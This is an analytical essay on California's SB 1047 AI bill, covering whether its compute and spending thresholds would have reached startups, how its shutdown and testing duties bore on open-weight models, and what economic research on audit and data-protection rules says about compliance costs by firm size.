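The campaign against the bill talked most about companies like the seed-stage startup, which was never close to the fine-tuning threshold. At the assumed price, $200,000 buys 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, and the startup would have needed 150 times as many to become a developer under the July text. Under the enrolled text, it would not have become a developer however far the price of computing fell, because it would still have been spending far less than $10 million.

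The $12 million firm is a closer case. Its budget buys 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 the test required. If the price of computing fell by 60 percent, the same budget would reach that threshold and the firm would become a developer. The state could also have made the firm a developer from 2027 by lowering the threshold. The cost condition does not exempt this firm, which spends more than $10 million. It would have exempted a firm that spent $5 million, which the July text could eventually have covered as computing prices fell.

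A startup that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model would have had to comply with every version of the bill. It would have faced the same requirements as Google for a safety protocol, tests, an annual audit and a signed statement. The maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation that caused serious harm and $45 million for a later one, in addition to any damages. To judge whether the startup had taken reasonable care, a court would have compared its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Those companies would probably have been much larger, with safety teams that the startup could not match.

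Only the February text put university laboratories at some risk of being covered, and that risk would have grown as cheap models caught up with the largest models of 2024. No version exempted academic research as such. A private university that trained a model at covered scale would have had a developer's duties. A state university might have argued that it was outside the bill, because the bill defined a "person" by listing companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization".

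### Which criticisms were right

Some criticisms were fair when first made but out of date by the time others repeated them. The California Chamber of Commerce complained to the committee of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to decide whether a model was safe before training it but could not test it until afterward. The committee agreed that this was confusing, and the confusion was one reason for abolishing the exemption. The Chamber went too far in concluding that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models altogether. A developer that did not qualify for the exemption could still train the model under the full set of duties, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

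Engine made a similar objection on 6 August, seven weeks after the change. The committee's text still required a safety protocol before training, but a developer's first certification was not due until 30 days after release. On the same day, NVCA attacked the duty to rule out any hazardous capability, which had also been removed in June.

In its letter of 21 June, Y Combinator objected to a fixed computing threshold, but the 20 June version of the bill already let the state adjust it. The founders had probably been reading the previous version.

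The August amendments addressed several points in Andreessen Horowitz's letter. Besides its point about the cost of fine-tuning, the firm had objected that competitors could use public records requests to obtain a developer's confidential documents. The enrolled text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests. It also limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, as Wiener had always said he intended.

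In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted a different ambiguity. The bill restricted commercial and public use of a dangerous model but did not mention private use, so companies with in-house models could not be sure whether the restriction applied to them. The enrolled text resolved this by extending the duties to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, which made the bill stricter for those companies.

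Other criticisms were wrong about every version of the bill. Y Combinator warned that courts might extend it to "pedestrian software", ignoring the requirement, present from February, that a model be trained at enormous scale or perform about as well as one that was. Midha worried that data and salaries might count towards the $100 million, but that condition, which had been in the bill for two weeks when his interview appeared, referred only to the cost of computing power at cloud prices. He had a slightly better point about earlier training runs, since the text did not say when one run ended and another began.

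Wiener also misdescribed his bill on a point that mattered to founders. He told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the June text also allowed the state to act on an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe.

Engine's fear that officials would lower the threshold to cover more companies was partly justified. They could have lowered the 10^26 figure, but a newly trained model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. The bill had no such minimum cost for fine-tuning until August.

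The enrolled text did not fully resolve the committee's doubt about fine-tuning by others. The original developer still had to take care over what other companies might do to its model, even though a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. This remained a problem for companies that release open-weight models.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that "there is no carve out for startups" in SB 1047. No version of the bill exempted a company for being young or having no revenue. Wiener's answer that startups were not covered was a prediction that none of them would train a model costing more than $100 million.

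## Whether the thresholds would have reached startups over time

Wiener's prediction was about the cost of a single training run, so public estimates of training costs offer a rough check on it. Andreessen Horowitz thought he was already wrong in 2024 because it believed that early-stage AI startups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training. It also cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, and called it "a virtual certainty" that many startups would soon pass the thresholds.

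### What 10^26 operations cost

The estimated cost of a training run is its total number of operations, divided by the number one chip usefully performs in an hour, multiplied by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers used. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so only part of this capacity does useful work. If that part is 40 percent, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a chip rents for $2 an hour, then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The 3 × 10^25 operations in the bill's fine-tuning test cost about $42 million.

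Rents and efficiency both varied, so the table gives the cost of 10^26 operations under other assumptions.

| Useful operations per second per chip | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 | $139 million | $185 million | $278 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $104 million | $139 million | $208 million |
| 5 × 10^14 | $83 million | $111 million | $167 million |

The cost is above $100 million in all but one of these cases, so a developer that met the computing threshold in 2024 would usually have met the cost threshold too.

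Newer chips do more work per hour. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of existing models, estimates that its larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 operations and 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 1.45 × 10^15 useful operations a second per chip. At this rate, and at an assumed rent of $4 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost $77 million. But the estimate implies that the chips did useful work about 65 percent of the time, which is very high. At 30 percent, which the paper treats as a conservative assumption, the cost would be $165 million.

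### What startups were spending in 2024

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of major training runs up to the end of 2023, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final run. The two most expensive publicly announced runs were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices, the measure SB 1047 used, were about twice as high on average, which would put the two runs at roughly $80 million and $60 million. These estimates do not clearly show that even OpenAI or Google had spent $100 million on one run by then, so it is very unlikely that early-stage startups were routinely doing so a few months later.

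The best-funded young companies were spending much less. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI development, lists Inflection AI's Inflection-2 at 10^25 operations, a figure Inflection published, and Mistral's first Large model at about 1.1 × 10^25. At $139 million for 10^26 operations, these runs cost around $15 million each. Epoch AI also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train".

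Training costs were rising quickly, though. Cottier and colleagues cite a claim by Amodei that frontier developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. Even if he was right, his claim was only about the leading developers.

Andreessen Horowitz's evidence was that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Cottier and colleagues help explain how a company can need that much money without spending it on one run. They assume that total computing costs, including experiments, failed attempts and other development work, are 1.2 to 4 times the cost of the final run. In the four models they studied most closely, research staff costs, including employee shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost. A company that buys its chips also has to pay for them up front. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire,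 twenty times the estimated cost of the training run.

The bill counted only the computing power used to train one model. A startup might reasonably raise several hundred million dollars to train a model whose final run costs $40 million, so Andreessen Horowitz would have had a good case if it had written that AI startups often need more than $100 million in capital.

### Why cheaper chips would not have been enough

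The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if it met both the computing and the spending thresholds. To fall under the bill, a developer therefore had to spend at least $100 million or the price of 10^26 operations, whichever was higher. When 10^26 operations cost $139 million, that was the minimum. If prices then fell by 28 percent, the minimum would drop to $100 million, and the bill would cover some developers that spent between those two amounts. Further price falls would not lower the minimum, so a startup with a training budget of $20 million would stay outside the bill.

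Cheaper chips would eventually have let developers train larger models without falling under the bill. If prices fell to a tenth of the assumed level, 10^26 operations would cost $14 million, and a developer would need more than 7 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

This change would probably have come early. Based on past trends, Cottier and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 38 percent more computing power each year. At that rate, the price of 10^26 operations would have fallen from $139 million to about $100 million within a year.

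Andreessen Horowitz's comparison with the export controls on supercomputers is weak here, because those controls had a performance limit but no price condition. The comparison works better for the fine-tuning test, which had no cost condition until August. Without that condition, the test could have covered startups as prices fell. A tenfold fall would have cut the cost of 3 × 10^25 operations from $42 million to about $4 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

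The firm counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The count is weak evidence about startups, because all three came from very large or exceptionally well-funded developers. Those developers had trained the models from scratch, so the fine-tuning test did not apply. Epoch AI later listed GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, below that level.

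### Rising budgets and a movable threshold

Growth in training costs could have brought more companies under the bill. The $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and calculated that on this trend the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A company spending a tenth as much as the leader would then have been close to the threshold.

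Most of the growth in training compute came from the richest developers spending more, though Andreessen Horowitz had cited its fourfold annual rate alongside Moore's Law, as if cheaper chips explained it. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the computing power of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year while investment in its hardware grows about threefold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for better chips and longer runs. A startup therefore could not keep up just by waiting for prices to fall.

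Costs have since risen a little more slowly than the trend. The writer Poleg, using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the most expensive known training run cost roughly $400 million, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. If costs had followed the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, it would have cost about eighteen times as much. But the data cover only some models, and the missing ones may have cost more.

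For models trained from scratch, the state's power to change the computing threshold from 2027 mattered less than Andreessen Horowitz and Engine feared. If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, a lower threshold could have added only developers that spent between $100 million and $139 million. Once that cost fell below $100 million, lowering the threshold would have added nobody. Raising the threshold could only have exempted developers, although Engine thought officials might raise it to keep up with the frontier and that this would also bring in more companies.

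The worry about cheaper chips applies better to SB 53, which California passed a year later, because that law has no cost condition for training. According to a statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, companies past 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. As prices fall, smaller developers will be able to pass the same threshold for much less. The law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a state department is to recommend changes to the law's definitions.

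### How many models, and from how many companies

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used or historically important. The forecast is very uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030 if investment levels off, and about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030 if investment booms. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise the threshold over time.

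These figures support Andreessen Horowitz's general point that a fixed computing threshold covers more and more models. They are less useful for estimating how many startups SB 1047 would have covered, because they leave out the bill's cost test. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing by 38 percent a year, 10^26 operations would cost between $20 million and $25 million in 2030. A developer would need four or five times that much computing to reach the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill would have left out many of the 200 models.

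The forecast also counts models rather than companies. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. They came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

Epoch AI put only two models on that list above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. It gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers had disclosed too little. As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. The real number of models over the threshold is probably well above two, but too little information is public to tell whether the forecast of 30 is on track.

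### Young companies with very large budgets

The first known model past the threshold was Grok-3, released in February 2025 by a young company, xAI. Elon Musk had founded xAI in 2023 and raised billions of dollars for it. At the prices assumed above, training Grok-3 would have cost around $640 million, so the model would have easily exceeded both of SB 1047's thresholds.

Anthropic probably passed them too, though this is less certain. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. Anthropic was founded in 2021. *The frontier*, an online overview of AI companies, reports that it raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and $13 billion that September at a valuation of $183 billion.

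Not every prominent young laboratory trains on this scale. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 45 trillion tokens (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or a ninth of the 10^26 threshold. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that the company then trained Inkling further with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That stage would have needed about eight times as much computing as the first for the total to reach the threshold.

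Reflection AI is a harder case. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection may not pay the full $6.3 billion. Open Source For You reports that the company discussed a valuation of $20 billion to $25 billion with investors, although it had not released a model by mid-2026.

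Reflection released its first model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch also cites a report in The Information that Reflection planned a larger version for early 2027. If B200 chips cost $4 an hour and run at 30 percent of their peak speed, a monthly payment of $150 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations. If Reflection spent two months' payments on training the larger model, the model would exceed both of SB 1047's thresholds.

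Axios calls Reflection a startup, and it fits Andreessen Horowitz's definition, which sets no upper limit on size. With only one small release, it could even be considered early-stage. Reflection is therefore the kind of company Andreessen Horowitz described in August 2024, but it appeared two years later and is highly unusual. Its computing bill for a single month is 300 times what Y Combinator invests in a new startup.

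## Whether the bill threatened the open models that startups use

Few startups will ever have Reflection's computing budget, but many build products on open-weight models that larger companies give away. If releasing a large model made its developer liable for what others did with it, the developer might stop releasing models. Startups would then lose a cheap input even though the bill placed no duties on them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* names Meta as an example of the companies that startups feared would close their models.

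Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* made this argument in July 2024, more carefully than the investors had. Meta had just released its largest Llama 3.1 model, by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train it, less than half the bill's threshold. The worry was Meta's next generation of models.

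Startups depended on open models. Cole Roberts, who ran the healthcare company Tulip Trials, wrote in a comment on the *Open Letter* to Newsom that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience at Y Combinator that open-weight models help small companies bring their ideas to market. It is less clear what the bill required of a company like Meta and how Meta would have responded.

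### Did the shutdown duty apply to downloaded copies?

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the shutdown duty would "devastate the open-source community". Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm …* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone could delete it. She expected students and academic researchers, who have little computing power of their own, to suffer too.

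Early drafts of the bill gave some reason for concern. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked how a developer could shut down a model that someone else had already downloaded. The 5 June version limited the shutdown duty to machines held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also made an exception for models under licences that anyone could accept without negotiation, as is true of most open-source licences. But the California Chamber of Commerce found the exception too hard to interpret.

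The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) then simplified the definition of a full shutdown to stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the last item mentioned control, so Andreessen Horowitz thought the duty applied to every covered model, wherever it was running, while Wiener thought it ended when a model left the developer's possession.

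Wiener had the better reading. The committee's text counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative. A file that a startup downloads from Meta is such a copy, so the duty did not apply to it unless Meta controlled it. The committee also explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into their hardware, and that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". But the firm had found a drafting flaw, because a court might have read "a covered model" to include every copy. In August, legislators added the words "controlled by a developer" to that item as well.

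Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, much like backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious problem if the switch were inside the model, but a developer can turn off its own servers without a built-in switch. The firm also argued that every model would need a switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether its model will be covered. But a developer training at this scale has to plan its computing budget in advance, and the bill calculated training costs using cloud prices at the start of training, so the developer could estimate beforehand whether its model would be covered.

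Li published her article on 6 August, before the final amendments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest text, the duty did not apply to open models outside the developer's control. In *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) added that the bill made this exception specifically so that open-source developers could comply.

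A startup that downloads a model is safer from a shutdown than one that pays for access. If a court ordered Meta to turn off a model, customers using it on Meta's servers would lose it at once, but existing downloads would keep working. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, so only a startup renting that much had reason to worry.

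### Precautions against other people's modifications

The shutdown amendments left developers responsible for what others might do to their models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer's tests to address "post-training modifications", which included removing a model's safeguards. Its ban on releasing dangerous models also covered the risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Neither rule was limited to copies that the developer controlled.

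This is much harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban customers. Meta trains Llama to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Understanding AI concluded that the only way for Meta to comply might be to keep the model closed. The August change excluded most cheap fine-tuning from the definition of a derivative, but it would have helped Meta only a little, because the company's tests still had to consider cheap modifications.

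On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open software or open models, told Wiener that developers could not responsibly certify such outcomes. They compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is poor because SB 1047 addressed mass casualties and comparable disasters, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

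Their criticism of the testing requirement was stronger. The committee's text required developers to identify specific tests that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" about derivatives, although the industry had not agreed on any such tests. The final text required only a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to evaluate the risk. Mozilla (2024) continued to warn of serious harm to open source after the bill had passed.

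OpenAI later showed what such testing could involve. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this copy did not reach OpenAI's own threshold for high-risk capability. Such a test cannot guarantee safety, because outsiders might still find a better method, but it suggests that a developer can learn a good deal about modified copies before releasing a model.

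The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open-source code cannot keep track of the changes other people make to it. The bill mostly did not require them to, since they had to report incidents involving derivatives only if they controlled the derivatives. But another clause required reasonable care to make the actions of all derivatives traceable "to the extent reasonably possible", which might not be very far for an open-weight model.

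### Liability after a catastrophe

Li wrote that when someone misused a model, SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable as well as the person responsible. The bill was narrower than that, because the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had violated it, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Its definition of critical harm also covered only harm that the developer's release had caused or materially enabled. A developer that tested its model properly but failed to foresee a misuse would have had a good defence.

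Wiener argued that developers already faced a greater risk under ordinary tort law, which lets anyone harmed by a model sue, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz replied that most software comes with a contract, and that California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract exists. This does little to answer Wiener, because someone injured by a biological weapon made using a Meta model would have no contract with Meta, and the injury would not be a purely financial loss. The firm's better point was that the bill added detailed new duties that the state could enforce, such as audits and written safety protocols.

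The civil penalties, a fraction of the cost of training, would probably not have deterred Meta on their own. Damages could have been far larger, because the bill set no limit on them. The comparison with other developers' safety protocols might also have counted against Meta, since developers of closed models can monitor how their models are used and Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies. It is hard to predict how a judge would have treated that difference.

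Understanding AI also noted that it was unclear whether a court would consider a model's benefits when deciding whether its risks were unreasonable. A language model might help someone carry out a cyberattack costing $500 million while helping many more people defend their systems, just as trucks are useful even though a few people turn them into bombs. The August change to "reasonable care" probably made courts more likely to consider such benefits, since negligence law commonly weighs the burden of a precaution against the danger it prevents. But a cautious lawyer might still have advised Meta not to release the model.

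### Would Meta have stopped releasing models?

The final bill's wording shows that it did not require a kill switch in downloaded models but did require precautions against other people's modifications. Claims about how judges would have applied the unreasonable risk standard, and whether Meta would have kept its models closed as a result, are predictions.

Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* reports that the company complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers" in a June 2024 letter to Wiener. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the same letter as saying that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. None of these statements committed Meta to withholding a model. As one of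 the few companies the bill was likely to cover, Meta had an interest in making the consequences sound severe. Marc Andreessen, whose firm made the same argument, sat on Meta's board.

In the letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren cited Meta's decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe. That decision makes the warning more plausible, since Meta was evidently willing to hold back a model because of the law. But Meta also had strong business reasons to release its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers had adopted them as standards. He expected open AI models to bring similar benefits.

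R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* described the bill as "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier". Part of its argument concerned the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly committee soon removed. The signatories also complained that falling computing costs would let a competitor train an equally good model six months later for less than $100 million, free of any regulation. If so, an open-weight developer could have done the same, and the bill would have delayed startups' access to open models of a given quality but not ended it.

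Understanding AI said there was a good chance of a two-tier market, with powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. This would happen if training costs rose above $100 million but stayed low enough for Meta to keep giving models away. If frontier models never cost that much, the bill would be irrelevant. If they cost far more, Meta might stop releasing them regardless of the law.

Wiener denied that the bill would stifle open-source development. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he thought it encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for the bill assured developers that they could release any covered model if they tested it and reasonably concluded that it had no highly hazardous capabilities.

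Mowshowitz, by contrast, accepted that the bill might prevent some releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Understanding AI. Bengio said open release calls for particular caution because a developer cannot take a model back once it is public. He cited an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in violation of the developer's terms.

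Mowshowitz's answer is convincing if testing shows that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, because a startup's savings on software would not justify releasing it. The answer is less convincing if the model is probably safe but its developer cannot prove it to a lawyer's satisfaction, because startups would then lose a useful model for little gain in safety. How common such cases would be depends on how dangerous the largest models are, and the two sides disagreed sharply about that. Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said there was an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming years.

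### Open models after the veto

In August 2024, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six leading open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking cited by The Markup. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models overtook American ones anyway. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and by that summer Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had the strongest open-weight models on most public rankings.

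Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but delayed the largest one, Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." He also told investors that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors. Meta was becoming less committed to open release even though SB 1047 had not become law, and Zuckerberg did not cite state liability law as a reason.

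OpenAI, by contrast, released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Thinking Machines Lab followed with Inkling in July 2026.

SB 1047 would probably not have covered any of these models. DeepSeek's published figures imply that the base model for R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Inkling's first stage of training took about a ninth of the threshold, and Behemoth had used about half, judging by the figures Meta gave when it announced the model. Startups therefore had several good open-weight models that the bill would not have covered, so the bill was less likely to have cut off their supply of open models in those years.

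This record cannot prove what would have happened if Newsom had signed the bill. Meta might have turned away from open release sooner or released Llama 4 as it did. OpenAI might have been less willing to publish gpt-oss if it had expected a larger successor to fall under the bill. Other laws may also have influenced these decisions, since the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and California passed SB 53 a month later.

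A better test would be a model that cost more than $100 million to train and that its developer wanted to release openly. The number of such models is unknown because companies publish too little about their training costs and the models they decide to keep closed.

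## What research finds about compliance costs and firm size

SB 1047's opponents relied on the premise that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones. Economists have tested this premise on other laws, mainly those on financial reporting and data protection. It mostly holds where a law applies to small firms, though the evidence is more mixed than the opponents suggested.

The usual explanation is fixed costs, which stay about the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a law requires an annual audit and a written risk assessment that together cost $300,000. That is 30 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million a year and 0.03 percent for a firm that earns $1 billion. The small firm may have to raise its prices or drop the product, and a founder who foresees the expense may never start the company.

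Variable costs grow with the business. If a law requires firms to send every customer a notice that costs ten cents, a firm with a thousand times as many customers pays a thousand times as much. Penalties can also grow with the business. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue, according to INFORMS, which publishes research journals.

Many real duties fall between the two. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, cites a survey of companies that comply with the act, a US law on financial reporting. Those with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance work, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. The largest companies spent more, but far less in proportion to their revenue.

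### Audit rules for public companies

Congress passed that law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts, and requires an outside auditor to check the assessment. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $75 million had to comply from 2004. Regulators repeatedly postponed the deadline for smaller companies, and Congress eventually exempted them permanently from the outside audit.

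Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the threshold to isolate the rule's effect by comparing similar companies with different duties. He found that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small firms overall. His sample had 301 firms, according to Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*. Because some of them might have lowered their float to escape the rule, Iliev used their floats from 2002, before regulators announced the threshold.

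Section 404 raised the average annual audit fee from $370,700 to $882,300, according to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007). For a company just above the threshold, the increase was about 0.7 percent of its float every year.

Supporters of the rule expected the cost to fall as companies and auditors gained experience. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors tested this on companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they estimated that companies that needed the outside audit paid 50 percent more in audit fees than exempt ones. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its earlier size. They also found no evidence that the audits made financial statements more reliable.

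GAO found a smaller effect in recent data. When a company lost its exemption between 2019 and 2023, its audit fees typically rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, and then levelled off. GAO warns that its sample of 98 companies does not represent all public companies. Many companies in the sample were probably larger than the firms McCallen studied, because newly public companies with revenue below $1.235 billion now have a separate exemption for up to five years.

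In *SOX after Ten Years* (2013), Srinivasan and Coates reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that the direct costs of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act fell disproportionately on smaller companies.

Fox News reported GAO's earlier finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. Most of the small companies did not yet have to comply with Section 404, so the gap cannot be mainly a direct effect of that rule and probably reflects the fixed cost of any audit.

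### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for technology startups. It covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including very small ones.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in European technology ventures with that in American and other ventures before and after the law. European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money. Monthly deals fell 26.1 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell 33.8 percent, according to a press release on PR Newswire. The study covers less than a year after the law took effect, so it cannot show whether investment later recovered. If investors moved money from Europe to the United States, the comparison would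 also overstate Europe's loss, because the same money would count as both a European decrease and an American increase.

In the study, the effect was much smaller between the law's passage in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards, so investors reacted mainly to the law in operation. That makes it less likely that SB 1047 was already driving investors away while it was before the California legislature. The effect was strongest for newer ventures, as Andreessen Horowitz's argument would predict, but also for ventures that work with data and ventures that sell to consumers, whose business depended on what the law regulated.

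In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead investments in European ventures, or to invest in them alone, after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. A startup that misses out on such an investor can lose an experienced adviser as well as money.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect in this literature, but also the most doubtful. The study covered 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove about a third of the apps out of the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no comparable group of apps that the law did not affect,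 which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from other changes in the store around May 2018. They thought the study probably overestimated the exits. App exits also don't measure firm exits, because a developer might abandon several neglected apps and stay in business.

Small firms can lose customers too. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside web technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised the market's relative concentration by 17 percent. Website owners worried about legal risk may have kept the best-known suppliers, so fixed costs need not explain this shift. AdExchanger's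 *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* describes the damage to competition as short-term.

### Why mid-sized firms carry the heaviest load

American data show that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their money on compliance, as they would if compliance costs were entirely fixed. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation, then combined the scores with official wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill went on compliance.

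On the narrowest measure, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms with around 500 employees spent a share about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the fall among large firms to economies of scale. A large firm can hire specialists to do all the compliance work, which costs less per employee than spreading it among managers who have other jobs. The rise among small firms is consistent with the many American rules that exempt them or impose lighter requirements on them. The researchers found no evidence that inspectors were more lenient with small firms.

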